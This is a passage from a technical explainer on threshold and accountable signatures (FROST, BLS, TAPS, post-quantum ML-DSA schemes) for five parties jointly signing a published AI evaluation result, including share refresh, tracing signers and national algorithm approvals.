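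Refreshing the shares doesn't change the group key, so readers notice no difference. The coordinator, however, needs new public keys for the individual shares to check partial signatures. An intruder on G1's computer during the refresh sees both the old share and the new one, so if G1 suspects a break-in, it should reinstall the machine first.

The five parties could refresh their shares once a year and whenever they suspect a theft. RFC 9591 gives no procedure for refreshing them. Brandão and Peralta's call for threshold schemes requires proofs of security against parties that break the protocol, but only a discussion of possible mechanisms for proactive security.

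### Repairing a lost share

If N loses its share, any three of the other parties can restore it by computing the curve's value at N's position, x = 5. D, E and G1, for example, multiply their new shares by 3, −8 and 6 and add the results. This gives 3 × 4 − 8 × 2 + 6 × 10 = 56, which is 1 modulo 11 and matches N's share in the table.

Each helper breaks its term into three random pieces that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the other two helpers. Each then adds the three pieces it holds and sends N only the total. The totals add up to N's share and reveal nothing else. If the helpers sent N their terms directly, N could divide each term by its multiplier and learn their shares.

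Repair lets the parties keep fewer backups, but they must check carefully who is requesting it. Someone who successfully impersonated N would receive a working share from three honest parties. It would be sensible to do repairs in person, or to require a request signed with N's ordinary long-term key. If N left its laptop on a train, the group should follow the repair with a refresh, so that whoever finds the old share can't combine it with newer ones.

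If N left for good, the parties could reshare the key to include its successor, as drand's members do, but a new group key would still be better.

### Why deletion matters

The owner of a stolen ordinary private key can revoke it by announcing that readers should reject any new signatures made with it. This works even though the thief still has the key, provided that readers hear the announcement and can tell when each signature was made.

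The parties can't revoke a single FROST share this way, because readers check signatures against only the group key and never see the shares. After a refresh or resharing, the old shares can still be used together to sign, so at least three of the five parties must delete theirs. A thief could then find at most two old shares, which are too few to sign.

Nobody can prove that a share was deleted, and copies may survive in backups or on discarded disks. Each party can make deletion easier by encrypting every backup of its share with a separate key kept in a module. Destroying that key makes all the encrypted copies unreadable.

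If a thief gets three shares from the same epoch, refreshing the shares doesn't help because the thief has the private key. The parties then have to publicly revoke the group key and generate a new one. They should also keep dated copies of their genuine signatures in a public log so that the thief can't pass off a new forgery as an old approval.

### Refresh when signatures show who signed

A list of separate signatures can't be refreshed this way. A thief who learns D's private key can sign as D for as long as readers accept D's published key. Boneh and colleagues say that companies holding digital assets for customers face this problem, and currently deal with it by regenerating all their keys and registering the new public key. Changing the public key is burdensome, so they do it less often than they would like.

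Boneh and colleagues designed the first accountable threshold signatures whose secret keys can change while the public key stays fixed. Their simplest design suits small groups and builds on threshold schemes in which every member must sign. For the five parties, each of the ten possible quorums of three would have its own signing key, which its members would have to use together. Each party would hold six shares, one for each quorum it belongs to. The members of a quorum can refresh their shares of its signing key, and the key that verifies a signature identifies the quorum that signed.

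Another design works for larger groups and uses two levels of keys:

1. The parties create a permanent group key that works only when all of them sign.
2. At the start of each epoch, they refresh their shares of the permanent key and generate new keys for an accountable scheme in which any three can sign.
3. They all sign the new public key with the permanent key, then delete the old secrets.
4. Each approval contains the epoch's public key, the permanent key's signature on it and the quorum's signature on the result statement.

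A reader needs to remember only the permanent key and the threshold. If the five parties used lists of Ed25519 keys as their epoch keys, an approval would take 416 bytes: 160 for the five public keys, 64 for the permanent key's signature and 192 for three individual signatures. Boneh and colleagues consider existing accountable schemes too inefficient for this design in large groups, so they built a new one with a constant-size public key.

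However, the permanent key has the same weakness as the IACR's election key. If one party loses its share, the group can't approve keys for the next epoch. A four-of-five rule for the permanent key would tolerate one loss, but four dishonest parties could then certify a false key in the fifth party's name. Boneh and colleagues leave open the problem of how to perform updates when members are absent. They also show that an accountable scheme can't rely on simple repair, because if three parties could restore G2's signing key, they could also sign in G2's name.

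They also adapted ordinary Schnorr and BLS signatures, which are faster but give weaker accountability. Suppose thieves stole G1's key in January and hold the keys of D, E and G2 in June. The thieves can approve a false result in June under any of these schemes. With the two-level design, they can't produce a signature that identifies D, E and G1 as the signers, because they never held those three keys in the same epoch. The faster schemes don't rule this out, so G1 could be blamed for a signature made with G2's key.

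## Can a third party tell which parties approved?

A third party can tell which parties approved if they used separate signatures or a BLS multi-signature. Under a three-of-five rule, threshold BLS and FROST signatures show only that at least three parties took part. A hybrid design hides the signers' identities from the public but lets a chosen party recover them.

### Accountable and private signatures

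Boneh and Komlo define the two extremes. Anyone can work out which parties made an accountable threshold signature. A private threshold signature reveals neither which parties signed nor t, the number of parties needed, even to someone who has seen many signatures on messages they chose.

An accountable scheme must also prevent framing, which means making a valid signature that traces to someone who did not sign. Boneh and Komlo define this with a game. The attacker corrupts as many parties as it likes, receives their private keys and can ask the other parties for partial signatures. It wins if it produces a valid signature that traces to nobody, or to an honest party that never signed that message. For example, if D, E, G1 and G2 are corrupt, they can approve any statement under a three-of-five rule, but they must not be able to make N appear among the signers.

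A scheme that passes this test is also safe against ordinary forgery. If D and E could make a valid signature by themselves, tracing it would have to name at least three parties, and at least one of them would be innocent.

*Accountable-Subgroup Multisignatures* (Micali, Ohta and Reyzin, 2001) defined accountability for multi-signatures. Under its definition, any subgroup of the potential signers can sign, and the signature must prove to any reader, without a trusted third party, which signers were in the subgroup and that each of them stood behind the message. The scheme has no built-in threshold, so each reader decides whether the subgroup is sufficient. This allows rules such as "the CEO or three senior vice-presidents". Boneh and Komlo note that adding a threshold to the public key turns such a scheme into an accountable threshold signature.

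### Adding the signers' names to the statement

The five parties can't make FROST accountable by adding a line to the result statement that names the signers. Micali and colleagues explain why. Any three parties can sign any text, so D, E and G1 could sign a statement that names G1, G2 and N. Any two groups of three out of five share a member, so at least one of the names must be genuine, but readers can't tell which. In a three-of-six group, all three names could be false.

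When each party signs separately, it is useful for the statement to name all the signers. In the basic scheme that Micali and colleagues take as their model, each member signs the message together with the list of co-signers, and readers reject the result unless everyone on the list has signed. If D, E, G1 and N all sign a statement that names the four of them, D cannot circulate a valid copy without G1's signature.

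The line also stops a coordinator from shielding a party it favors. Suppose N doesn't want its name on a result but is willing to sign if the others can't reach three signatures. Without the line, N could send its signature to the coordinator and ask the coordinator to include it only if needed. Micali and colleagues call a coordinator who agrees to this a "guardian angel".

The drawback is that the parties must know who will sign before they start. If N drops out, the other three have to sign a new statement. Micali and colleagues left open whether a more compact scheme could let the parties decide afterwards who the signers are. BLS multi-signatures made this possible two years later.

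### What each design reveals

A third party can tell who signed from a list of separate signatures, or from a BLS multi-signature, which includes a bitmap identifying its signers. For multi-signatures with short public keys, Boneh and colleagues require that even n − 1 dishonest parties cannot make it appear that the remaining party signed.

According to Boneh and colleagues, an accountable signature, which identifies its signers, must be at least log₂(N) bits long, where N is the number of possible quorums. The five parties have ten possible quorums of three, so four bits are enough to identify the quorum. A 500-of-1,000 group needs 995 bits, almost twice the size of a FROST signature. A fixed-length signature therefore can't identify the quorum in groups of every size.

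MuSig2 produces a signature of fixed length, but it requires every key holder to sign. Nick, Ruffing and Jin (2022), in *MuSig2 for BIP340-compatible Multi-Signatures*, point out that an observer of the Bitcoin blockchain can't distinguish this signature from one person's. However, anyone who has the five parties' public keys can compute the combined key and check that it verifies the signature, which shows that all five signed.

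An outsider can also tell which parties approved from a FROST or threshold BLS signature if the rule is five-of-five, because a valid signature then requires all five to sign. The outsider has to know the rule and trust the record of the key ceremony.

With a lower threshold, FROST hides the quorum. In the earlier two-of-three toy example, the private key was 42 and the signing shares were 59, 76 and 93, modulo 101. Suppose that the challenge is 10 and that the effective nonces of whichever pair signs add up to 90:

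| Signers | Lagrange weights | Effective nonces | Partial signatures | Sum, modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 52 and 50 | 61 and 29 | 37 and 69 | 5 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 and −1 | 40 and 50 | 8 and 98 | 5 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 and −2 | 20 and 70 | 78 and 28 | 5 |

Each pair gets 5 because its weighted shares add up to 42, and 90 + 10 × 42 leaves a remainder of 5. In practice, different quorums would choose different nonces and produce different signatures. But the nonces add up to a random number whoever chooses them, so each signature is equally likely to have come from any pair. Micali and colleagues explain this geometrically, saying that once the signers have reconstructed the curve, nothing shows which points they used. Threshold BLS reveals even less, since every quorum produces the same signature on a given statement.

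Poelstra considers such signatures unsuitable when the law may care who signed, for example when a court needs to know whether an escrow agent helped to move some money. The same question could arise about D. Under the three-of-five rule, the ten possible trios are:

- with D: D-E-G1, D-E-G2, D-E-N, D-G1-G2, D-G1-N and D-G2-N
- without D: E-G1-G2, E-G1-N, E-G2-N and G1-G2-N

Four of the ten leave out D, so a valid signature does not show that D approved. At least one of G1, G2 and N must have approved, though, because D and E are only two parties. If the parties build a veto for D into the group key, a valid signature also shows that D took part, but only to readers who know how the key was made.

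| Design | What a valid signature shows | Can D sign and later deny it? |
|---|---|---|
| List of separate signatures | The name of each party on the list | No |
| BLS multi-signature with a bitmap | The name of each signer | No |
| MuSig2 | Every key holder signed | No |
| Threshold BLS | At least t parties signed | Yes, unless t = n |
| FROST | At least t parties signed | Yes, unless t = n |

Even where the table says no, D could claim that someone stole its key.

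Boneh and Komlo's definition of privacy also requires hiding the threshold, but the five parties have no reason to do so, because readers need to know how many approvals a result required.

### Leaks outside the signature

People with other information may still be able to identify the quorum. The coordinator knows who sent partial signatures and who didn't reply. In FROST, the signers know too, because each receives a numbered list of everyone's nonce commitments. Boneh and Komlo add that the quorum that produced a private Schnorr signature can often recognise the signature later from the random numbers used to make it. If D keeps its records, it can look up an old signature and see who else signed.

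However, the coordinator's log is poor evidence against dishonest signers. Boneh and Komlo point out that such signers could persuade the coordinator not to record a session, or to delete the entry afterwards.

Saved partial signatures can be better evidence. In threshold BLS, anyone who has the public keys for the individual shares can check which party's share produced a partial signature. *Prefix Consensus For Censorship Resistant BFT* (2026) uses this in a protocol for agreement among many computers. If the coordinator leaked G1's partial signature, G1 would find it hard to deny having signed. G1 could still claim that other parties conspired to forge it, because any three of them could pool their shares, compute G1's share and sign with it.

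Partial signatures in MuSig2 are weaker evidence. Nick and colleagues warn that someone can forge one without knowing the private key. AdamISZ explains in *Forgery with a fake key in MuSig2* that the forger must also act as at least one other signer. D could fake a contribution from E that passed the individual check, but D could not then make a valid contribution of its own, so the session would not produce a joint signature. A record of an unfinished session therefore does not prove that E was willing to sign.

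Network records can also reveal who signed. For example, G1's internet provider might see G1 connect to the coordinator a few minutes before each signature appears.

Public statements quickly narrow down who could have signed. If N says it did not sign and readers believe it, only four possible trios remain. If all trios are equally likely, the probability that D signed rises from 60 to 75 per cent. If G2 then says the same and is also believed, the signers must be D, E and G1. To keep the signers' names hidden, every party must stay silent, including those that refused to sign.

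### Sealing a record of the signers

Poelstra's *Threshold signatures and accountability* proposes a compromise between accountable and private signatures. The signers first make an accountable signature, such as a list of separate signatures, and keep it secret. They then hash it together with R, their combined nonce commitment for the public signature, to get k. They publish R · g^k in place of R and add k to the sum of their partial signatures. The result passes the normal check and looks like any other Schnorr signature.

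Any signer can later reveal R and the list, and anyone can check that they match the published signature. Each signer can confirm that the hash is there before sending its partial signature, so one honest signer is enough to insist on a proper record and reveal it later.

If all the signers want to stay anonymous, though, they can include a meaningless hash or leave it out, and outsiders won't notice. Poelstra says that no change to the keys or the checking procedure can prevent this as long as any quorum can still sign. A party that didn't sign also can't prove that it didn't.

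The five parties could get much the same result without modifying FROST. They would sign the statement separately, keep those signatures sealed, and add a hash of the signatures to the version they sign jointly. This has the same weakness if all the signers are dishonest.

### Encrypting the names to a tracer

Boneh and Komlo's hybrid scheme, TAPS (Threshold, Accountable and Private Signature), ensures that every valid signature contains an encrypted record of the signers' names. Only the tracer, who holds a secret tracing key, can decrypt it. The signature also includes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without revealing anything else, that the encrypted part contains a valid approval by enough parties. Signers who leave out or falsify the names can't produce this proof.

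The efficient version uses Schnorr signatures, and each party has its own key pair. For the five parties, it would work as follows:

1. The quorum makes a Schnorr multi-signature (R, z), which is valid under the product of its members' public keys.
2. The coordinator publishes R but encrypts z to the tracer.
3. It writes the quorum as five bits, as in a BLS bitmap, and encrypts each bit to the tracer.
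4. It adds a proof that z and the bits fit R and the statement, that each bit is 0 or 1, and that the bits add up to t.
5. It signs the whole package with a key of its own.

The coordinator has to encrypt z because otherwise a reader could identify the signers by checking the signature against each of the ten possible products of three public keys. The coordinator can safely publish R, which is a product of random values and doesn't reveal who chose them.

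The coordinator's own signature stops outsiders from altering a package, sending it to the tracer and learning from the answer. Someone who stole the coordinator's key might find out who signed, but could not use it to forge an approval or frame anyone.

The encryption method is called ElGamal. In the toy group modulo 23 with g = 2, suppose the tracer's secret number for D is 3, so its public key is 2^3 = 8. The coordinator picks the random number 4 and publishes 2^4 = 16. It also publishes a second number, which is 8^4 = 2 modulo 23 if D did not sign, or 2 × 8^4 = 4 modulo 23 if it did. The tracer computes 16^3, which is also 2 modulo 23, and divides the second number by it. A result of 1 means D did not sign, and 2 means it did. In a group of realistic size, outsiders couldn't tell the two cases apart.

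The coordinator uses the same random number for all five bits, so the tracer needs a separate key for each party. With only one key, equal bits would look the same, and outsiders could see which parties had acted alike.

For n parties, the signature contains n + 4 group elements and 2n + 5 numbers. With five parties, that is 9 group elements and 15 numbers at 32 bytes each, or about 768 bytes. An Ed25519 signature from the coordinator would add 64 bytes. The public key has 2n + 4 group elements, or 448 bytes for five parties. FROST needs far less space, but the difference hardly matters for a published evaluation result.

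Software is a bigger obstacle. Boneh and Komlo warn that programmers easily make mistakes when turning this kind of proof into one that readers can check by themselves, and they recommend using an established implementation.

TAPS can also enforce more complicated rules, such as a minimum number of signers from each of two groups. The five parties could prove they had satisfied the rule "any three, including G2 or N" without revealing which of the two had signed. A FROST signature can show that the rule was met only if the parties build it into the group key.

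However, a published TAPS signature hides the signers' names only as long as its encryption holds. Someone with a large quantum computer could break the ElGamal version and read the names in old signatures. *Lattice Based Threshold Accountable and Private Signature* (2024) presents the first version based on problems thought to be hard even for quantum computers. FROST and threshold BLS signatures do not contain the signers' names, even in encrypted form.

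### Who should be able to trace?

Rivals will find it hard to agree on a tracer. If N holds the tracing key, it can look up the signers of every result without telling anyone, and so can anyone who hacks or bribes N. N could also lose the key, as one of the IACR's trustees did, or destroy it on purpose. In group signatures, an older design, a trusted manager can identify the one member who signed. Micali and colleagues objected to this design because someone who wanted to avoid accountability could destroy the manager's computer.

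The parties can use Shamir's method to split the tracing key so that nobody holds all of it. *Electronic Reporting Using SM2-Based Ring Signcryption* (2025) does this in a system for anonymous reports. To identify a signer, a minimum number of supervisors each publish a partial decryption and prove that they used their real share. Together, the partial decryptions reveal the signer's public key but not the tracing key.

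In the toy case, the tracer's number 3 could be split using the line 3 + 2x modulo 11, which gives the first two holders the shares 5 and 7. Raising 16 to these powers gives 6 and 18 modulo 23. Their Lagrange weights are 2 and −1, so they compute 6²/18 = 2, the same number the single tracer used.

The parties then have to decide how many holders must cooperate to trace a result. Suppose the five parties hold the shares themselves and tracing requires three holders. D, E and G1 could approve a false result and then refuse to help trace it, leaving G2 and N one share short. Parties outside the quorum can trace a result without the signers' help only if tracing requires at most n − t holders, which is two here. But then D and E could look up the signers of every result, and the signers would be hidden only from the public.

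It would be better to give the shares to outsiders, such as audit offices in three countries, and require any two of them to sign. One office could still secretly sell its share. *TSS-PV* (Luong, Park and colleagues, 2025) studies secret sharing that makes such leaks traceable to their source.

### DeTAPS and HiTAPS

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability*, criticise TAPS for relying on one honest coordinator and one honest tracer, and for letting the tracer act without anyone else's approval. In their design, DeTAPS, several authorised organisations run a shared blockchain, and their computers do the combining and tracing inside secure enclaves. The blockchain's rules determine which computer does each job, so attackers can't predict which one to target. The tracer also needs a set number of notaries to agree. If the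 signature concerned a company's frozen assets, for instance, the notaries might include the police and a finance department.

*Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability via Secretly Designated Witnesses* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes HiTAPS, which has no enclaves and keeps the single coordinator and tracer. Witnesses must help to decrypt a signature before the tracer can identify the signers. In tests, combining a signature by five signers took 217 milliseconds, and tracing one with five witnesses took 370 milliseconds. HiTAPS is meant to hide the witnesses' identities from the coordinator, but in the paper's system model the coordinator decrypts the list of witnesses to find out where to send the data.

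In both designs, the signers choose the people who must later agree to a trace. This may suit a company that wants to protect its staff, but D, E and G1 could choose friendly witnesses before they signed a false result. If the five parties used either design, they should name the witnesses in the founding document. With DeTAPS, the secrecy of the signers' names would also depend on the maker of the enclave chips.

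### Should the signers be named?

Readers who know which parties signed can consider who they are as well as how many there are. They can give less weight to approval by a bloc such as D, E and G1, and they can see which parties did not sign.

Identifying the signers can also reveal that a key was stolen. In his talk, Poelstra gives the example of a key that its owner keeps offline but that appears in a signature. Boneh and colleagues report that accountable schemes are common in finance, and that Ethereum needs one to penalise validators who misbehave.

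Micali and colleagues argue that anonymity may encourage cheating. For example, company officers would be more tempted to sell off assets for their own benefit if nobody could find out who had signed. Anonymity could also encourage carelessness, since an institute that approved results without checking them would not risk its reputation.

On the other hand, hidden approval can protect an honest institute from pressure. Suppose D is an important company in G1's country, and the government there tells G1 not to approve a poor score. If the parties sign separately and G1 approves anyway, everyone will see that it disobeyed. With FROST, the government can't tell from the signature whether G1 approved, just as someone who buys a vote in a secret ballot can't check how the voter voted. The protection is weaker than in a large election because there are only five possible signers, and the government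 could demand G1's records. G1 is safer if the coordinator is outside the country and the signers delete their logs.

The same secrecy lets a party deny having agreed. A joint signature was supposed to stop D from approving one figure and later advertising another. With a three-of-five FROST signature, D could approve a refusal rate of 71 per cent, announce 78 per cent a month later and claim that the other parties had outvoted it. The signature would not disprove this claim, and it would not clear G2 if G2 had refused to sign and people blamed it for the result.

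The parties could also combine the two approaches. D and E would sign separately under their own names, while G1, G2 and N shared a two-of-three FROST key. Readers would know that D and E had both committed to the figure and that at least two of the three outside bodies had approved it, but not which ones. However, requiring both D's and E's signatures would give each a veto.

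## Will the signature still be trusted in ten years, and in every country?

D's signature commits D to a figure only as long as nobody else can sign in D's name. FROST, BLS and Ed25519 all rely on the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms on elliptic curves. An attacker who could solve that problem could compute the private key s from the published key g^s. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could do this quickly. No one has announced a machine anywhere near that size.

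FROST and threshold BLS have a single group key, so such an attacker could recover the whole private key with one calculation, without stealing any signing shares. The parties could not prevent this by generating, storing and refreshing their shares carefully. With a list of Ed25519 signatures or a BLS multi-signature, the attacker would have to break three keys, which would take only about three times as long.

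### Back-dated approvals

Suppose that in 2036 someone computes the five parties' private key. They write and sign a statement, dated 12 February 2027, that the model refused 780 of 1,000 requests in run 4, and post it beside the original, where the number is 710. Both signatures pass every check. The date doesn't show which statement is genuine, because the forger could write any date. D could also claim that the genuine statement is the forgery.

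As with a stolen key, revocation alone would not help readers tell an old signature from a new, backdated one. Before the key becomes breakable, the parties therefore need to gather evidence of when each signature was made.

### Timestamps, printed hashes and re-signing

Hash functions resist quantum attacks much better than elliptic curves do. The best known quantum method for finding a file that matches a given 256-bit hash takes about 2^128 steps, which is still far too many to be practical. If the parties publish a file's hash in 2027, they can therefore use it in 2036 to prove that the file existed by 2027.

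A timestamp authority provides this evidence as a service. It receives the hash of a file, adds the time and signs both. The file must include the finished signature as well as the statement. Otherwise, D could get a timestamp in 2027 for an unsigned statement with the false score, wait until the key is breakable, and then forge the signature. The file should also include the founding document and the transcript of the key ceremony, because a reader in 2036 will need to know whose keys these were.

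If the authority signs with elliptic curves or RSA, the same quantum computer can forge its timestamps. The parties can avoid this by using an authority that uses post-quantum signatures, or by putting the hash somewhere that is hard to alter. The company Surety began printing hashes in the *New York Times* in 1995. G1 and G2 could do the same in their official journals.

One printed hash can cover many results. The parties hash each file, then hash those hashes in pairs, repeating until one hash is left. A reader needs only three other hashes to confirm that the file for run 4 was among eight files, or ten if there were a thousand.

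The parties can also use a newer algorithm to re-sign the old statement, together with its signature and timestamp. They must do this before the old algorithm fails, since they could otherwise re-sign a forgery. Re-signing also gives each party a second chance to refuse, and N may no longer exist. An archive can instead renew the timestamp without the parties' consent, by asking an authority that uses a stronger algorithm to timestamp the whole package. The Evidence Record Syntax, an internet standard for long-term archives, describes how to do this repeatedly and how to replace an ageing hash function.

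### The official timetables

The main US timetable is in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, which Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026) published at NIST in October. According to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), the timetable deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030, which in NIST's usage means people may still use them but must accept some risk. NIST will disallow them entirely after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

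US government systems have less time. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that an executive order of June 2026 requires the most important systems to use post-quantum digital signatures by 2031. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) notes that the NSA's own rules set a deadline of 1 January 2027 for national security systems. Under the European Union's 2025 roadmap, member states should move high-risk uses to post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030 and as many others as feasible by 2035. The United Kingdom's corresponding dates are 2031 and 2035.

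The US dates will probably move earlier. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that NIST is reassessing its quantum-vulnerable standards and will soon release a faster timetable.

### Anthropic's lattice results

The leading replacement for elliptic-curve signatures is ML-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024. Its security depends on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points, in this case in hundreds of dimensions. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some structured lattice problems in the same family.

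The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the algorithm does not come close to breaking ML-DSA. Even against the smallest version, it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Older attacks need much less computation but are still impractical.

The result matters because the algorithm's running time grows more slowly than expected as one dimension of the lattice, n, increases. ML-DSA keeps n at 256 and reaches higher security levels by using more components instead, so the finding does not translate directly into a weakness. CIRG expects the attack to improve, but considers it an open question whether improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the actual standards. It also mentions separate work, building on an OpenAI result, that gives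 slightly faster attacks on structured lattices with ordinary computers.

The panel still recommends moving to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break existing systems with far fewer resources. It advises users to choose the highest security level they can support and to combine schemes that are based on different mathematics. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards.

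### The unpublished discoveries

A second set of findings could affect the five parties much sooner. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged a faster switch. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report in The Register that says British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery.

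Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, not the software. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies now plan to migrate their systems by the middle of 2027 instead of several years later.

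Neither the companies nor the agencies have named an attack algorithm or said what resources an attack would require. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that elliptic curves of about 256 bits are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The NSA's list of algorithms to look for includes Ed25519's family and pairing-based cryptography but omits RSA and the larger curve P-384. BLS12-381 is also in the affected range, since its group order has 255 bits despite its name. Valsorda thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would hardly be urgent without a machine to run it on.

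Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less convinced by the same list. The NSA had recommended P-384 and RSA of 3,072 bits or more in earlier guidance, so the list could look the same even if nobody had found a new attack. Matishak and Martin add that none of the listed algorithms had approval for national security systems anyway.

Other evidence is second-hand. Soghoian reports that Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, was broken. Cryptographers use "broken" even for attacks that may be far from practical. Cloudflare's chief executive, whose company had a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. More detail may be slow to arrive because, according to a Reuters story that Soghoian cites, the NSA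 has halted the labs' research on AI and cryptography and wants a first look at any future findings.

The public evidence does not settle whether Ed25519 is weaker than its designers intended, but it gives the parties a reason not to wait until 2030 to timestamp a result signed in 2027. Someone may learn to forge signatures without announcing it, so the parties should print or log the hash on the day they sign.

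A larger curve would be a partial stopgap. The best published attack on Ed25519 with ordinary computers takes about 2^126 steps. Of the five options in the FROST specification, only Ed448 uses a curve well above 256 bits. The same attack on Ed448 would take about 2^223 steps, and its signatures are 114 bytes instead of 64. A large quantum computer would break Ed448 too, and the NSA's list of algorithms to look for includes its whole family.

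### Why ML-DSA is hard to share

ML-DSA signing looks like Schnorr signing. The signer picks a secret random mask y, hashes a commitment to it together with the message to get a challenge c, and answers with z = y + cs, where s is the private key. In ML-DSA, however, y and s consist of small numbers, and the verifier rejects any z that is too large. Because the mask is small, it does not always hide the key.

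Suppose y is a random whole number from −10 to 10 and cs is between −2 and 2. If the signer released z = 12, everyone would know that cs = 2, because no other value of cs could produce 12. The signer therefore releases z only if it is between −8 and 8. Each of those 17 values is equally likely whatever cs is, so a released z reveals nothing about cs. If z falls outside the range, the signer starts again with a new y.

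At the highest security level, ML-DSA-87, z contains 1,792 such numbers, and a single one out of range spoils the attempt. A lone signer needs about four attempts on average, which takes a fraction of a millisecond. For a group, this rejection step causes serious trouble:

- **Rejected answers leak.** The parties can't send their partial answers to a coordinator and let it test the total, because an answer that fails the test may reveal part of the key.
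- **Attempts rarely succeed together.** Each signer could instead test its own answer first. But three answers must add up to one that fits the standard's limit, so each mask has to be about a third of the usual size. As a rough estimate, that cuts each signer's chance from 1/4 to 1/64, and the chance that all three succeed to about one in 262,000.
- **Lagrange weights are too big.** In the toy FROST example, the weights 52 and 50 did no harm, because a nonce could be any number modulo 101. A mask between −10 and 10 can't hide a share multiplied by 52.
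- **Rounding doesn't add up.** ML-DSA hashes only the leading digits of the commitment. Two parties who each hold 2.4 would round to 2 and get a total of 4, although 4.8 rounds to 5.

### Mithril, Quorus and TALUS

Three designs in NIST's threshold programme produce ordinary ML-DSA signatures, and each approaches these problems differently.

Mithril avoids Lagrange weights by splitting the private key into small pieces that the signers can simply add. For a three-of-five rule, it creates ten pieces, one for each possible trio, and gives every party the six that belong to its trios. Any three parties hold all ten pieces between them, but D and E together lack the piece that belongs to G1, G2 and N. The signers then run many attempts in parallel so that at least one is likely to succeed. The number of pieces rises quickly with the size of the group, and Mithril supports at most six parties,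 which is enough for the five here.

In Quorus, the parties add up the answer and check its size using secure multi-party computation, a family of methods for calculating with numbers that nobody sees in full. They reveal the answer only if it passes the check. This works for larger groups than Mithril's method, but the parties' computers have to exchange more messages, which is awkward for an institute that keeps its share on an offline laptop.

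TALUS moves most of the work to a preparation stage, before the parties know what they will sign, and is designed to need a single round of messages once they do. Each party would have to store unused secrets safely and never use one twice, as with FROST's advance commitments.

All three teams have also submitted a method for generating the shared key, according to NIST. The Mithril and TALUS teams have indicated that patents may apply.

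### Hash-based threshold signatures

Some post-quantum signatures rely only on hash functions. In the simplest kind, the signer publishes the hashes of many secret strings and signs by revealing the strings that the message selects. These schemes rely on the oldest and best-tested assumptions in the field, but they lack the algebraic structure that would let signers add partial signatures together.

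A dealer can work around this by masking each secret string with one string from each of the required signers and publishing a table of the masked strings. To sign, those signers reveal their strings for the selected positions, and the coordinator removes the masks. The drawbacks are that the table is large and the dealer knows the whole key. Signers also have to keep track of which strings they have used, because revealing too many lets an outsider forge signatures. Haystack, in NIST's first round of previews, is a threshold scheme for hash-based signatures.

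### NIST's threshold call

NIST has no standard for threshold signatures yet. Brandão and Peralta list four aims for its call for threshold schemes: build up reference material, test how well existing NIST algorithms work when several parties share the key, assess new types of algorithm, and examine how ready threshold schemes are for quantum attacks.

The call has two classes. Class N covers algorithms that NIST already specifies, and Class S covers special algorithms that NIST does not specify. A threshold signature in Class N must pass the ordinary verification check.

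| Scheme | Class | Resists known quantum attacks? |
|---|---|---|
| FROST | N | No |
| Threshold BLS | S | No |
| Mithril, Quorus, TALUS | N | Yes |
| Haystack | N | Yes |

The teams presented plans for 26 entries in January 2026, 10 in July, and 24 in September and October. Brandão (2026), in *Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop*, had originally announced October for the full packages, but NIST had still not set a deadline after the third round. Public analysis of the packages will lead to a report that may inform later recommendations, so G1 can't treat an entry on NIST's list as approval.

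The call also requires about 128 bits of security against ordinary computers. If Valsorda is right about 256-bit curves, FROST and threshold BLS with their usual curves would no longer meet that requirement.

### Five ML-DSA signatures in a list

The five parties do not have to wait for any of this, because each can already sign separately with ML-DSA or the hash-based SLH-DSA, both NIST standards.

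| Algorithm | One signature | Five signatures | Five signatures with public keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 64 bytes | 320 bytes | 480 bytes |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 bytes | 12,100 bytes | 18,660 bytes |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 bytes | 16,545 bytes | 26,305 bytes |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 bytes | 23,135 bytes | 36,095 bytes |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 7,856 bytes | 39,280 bytes | 39,440 bytes |

Even the largest of these lists takes less space than a small photograph. Threshold ML-DSA-87 would reduce 36 kilobytes to about 7, including the key, but that is a small benefit for the work of holding a shared key ceremony and relying on unfinished software. It would still appeal to parties who want to hide which of them signed.

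### Which signatures does each country accept?

Mathematical strength does not guarantee that a ministry will accept a signature. Many governments have their own lists of approved algorithms.

**The United States** approves ECDSA (on the curves P-256, P-384 and P-521), EdDSA (the family that includes Ed25519), RSA, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, but not BLS. FROST can produce ordinary Ed25519 signatures, although its threshold procedure is not itself approved.

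**The European Union**'s agreed list includes the same three P curves, the European Brainpool curves and ML-DSA. Under EU law, an organisation signs with an electronic seal, which must be uniquely linked to its creator and under that creator's control. Five institutions sharing one group key would struggle to meet these conditions, but each could add its own seal to a list of signatures.

**China** uses SM2, a signature scheme based on a 256-bit elliptic curve. In February 2025 a Chinese standards institute opened its own international call for post-quantum algorithms, so China may not adopt ML-DSA.

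**Russia** uses GOST R 34.10-2012, with elliptic curves of 256 or 512 bits, and is also developing post-quantum algorithms of its own.

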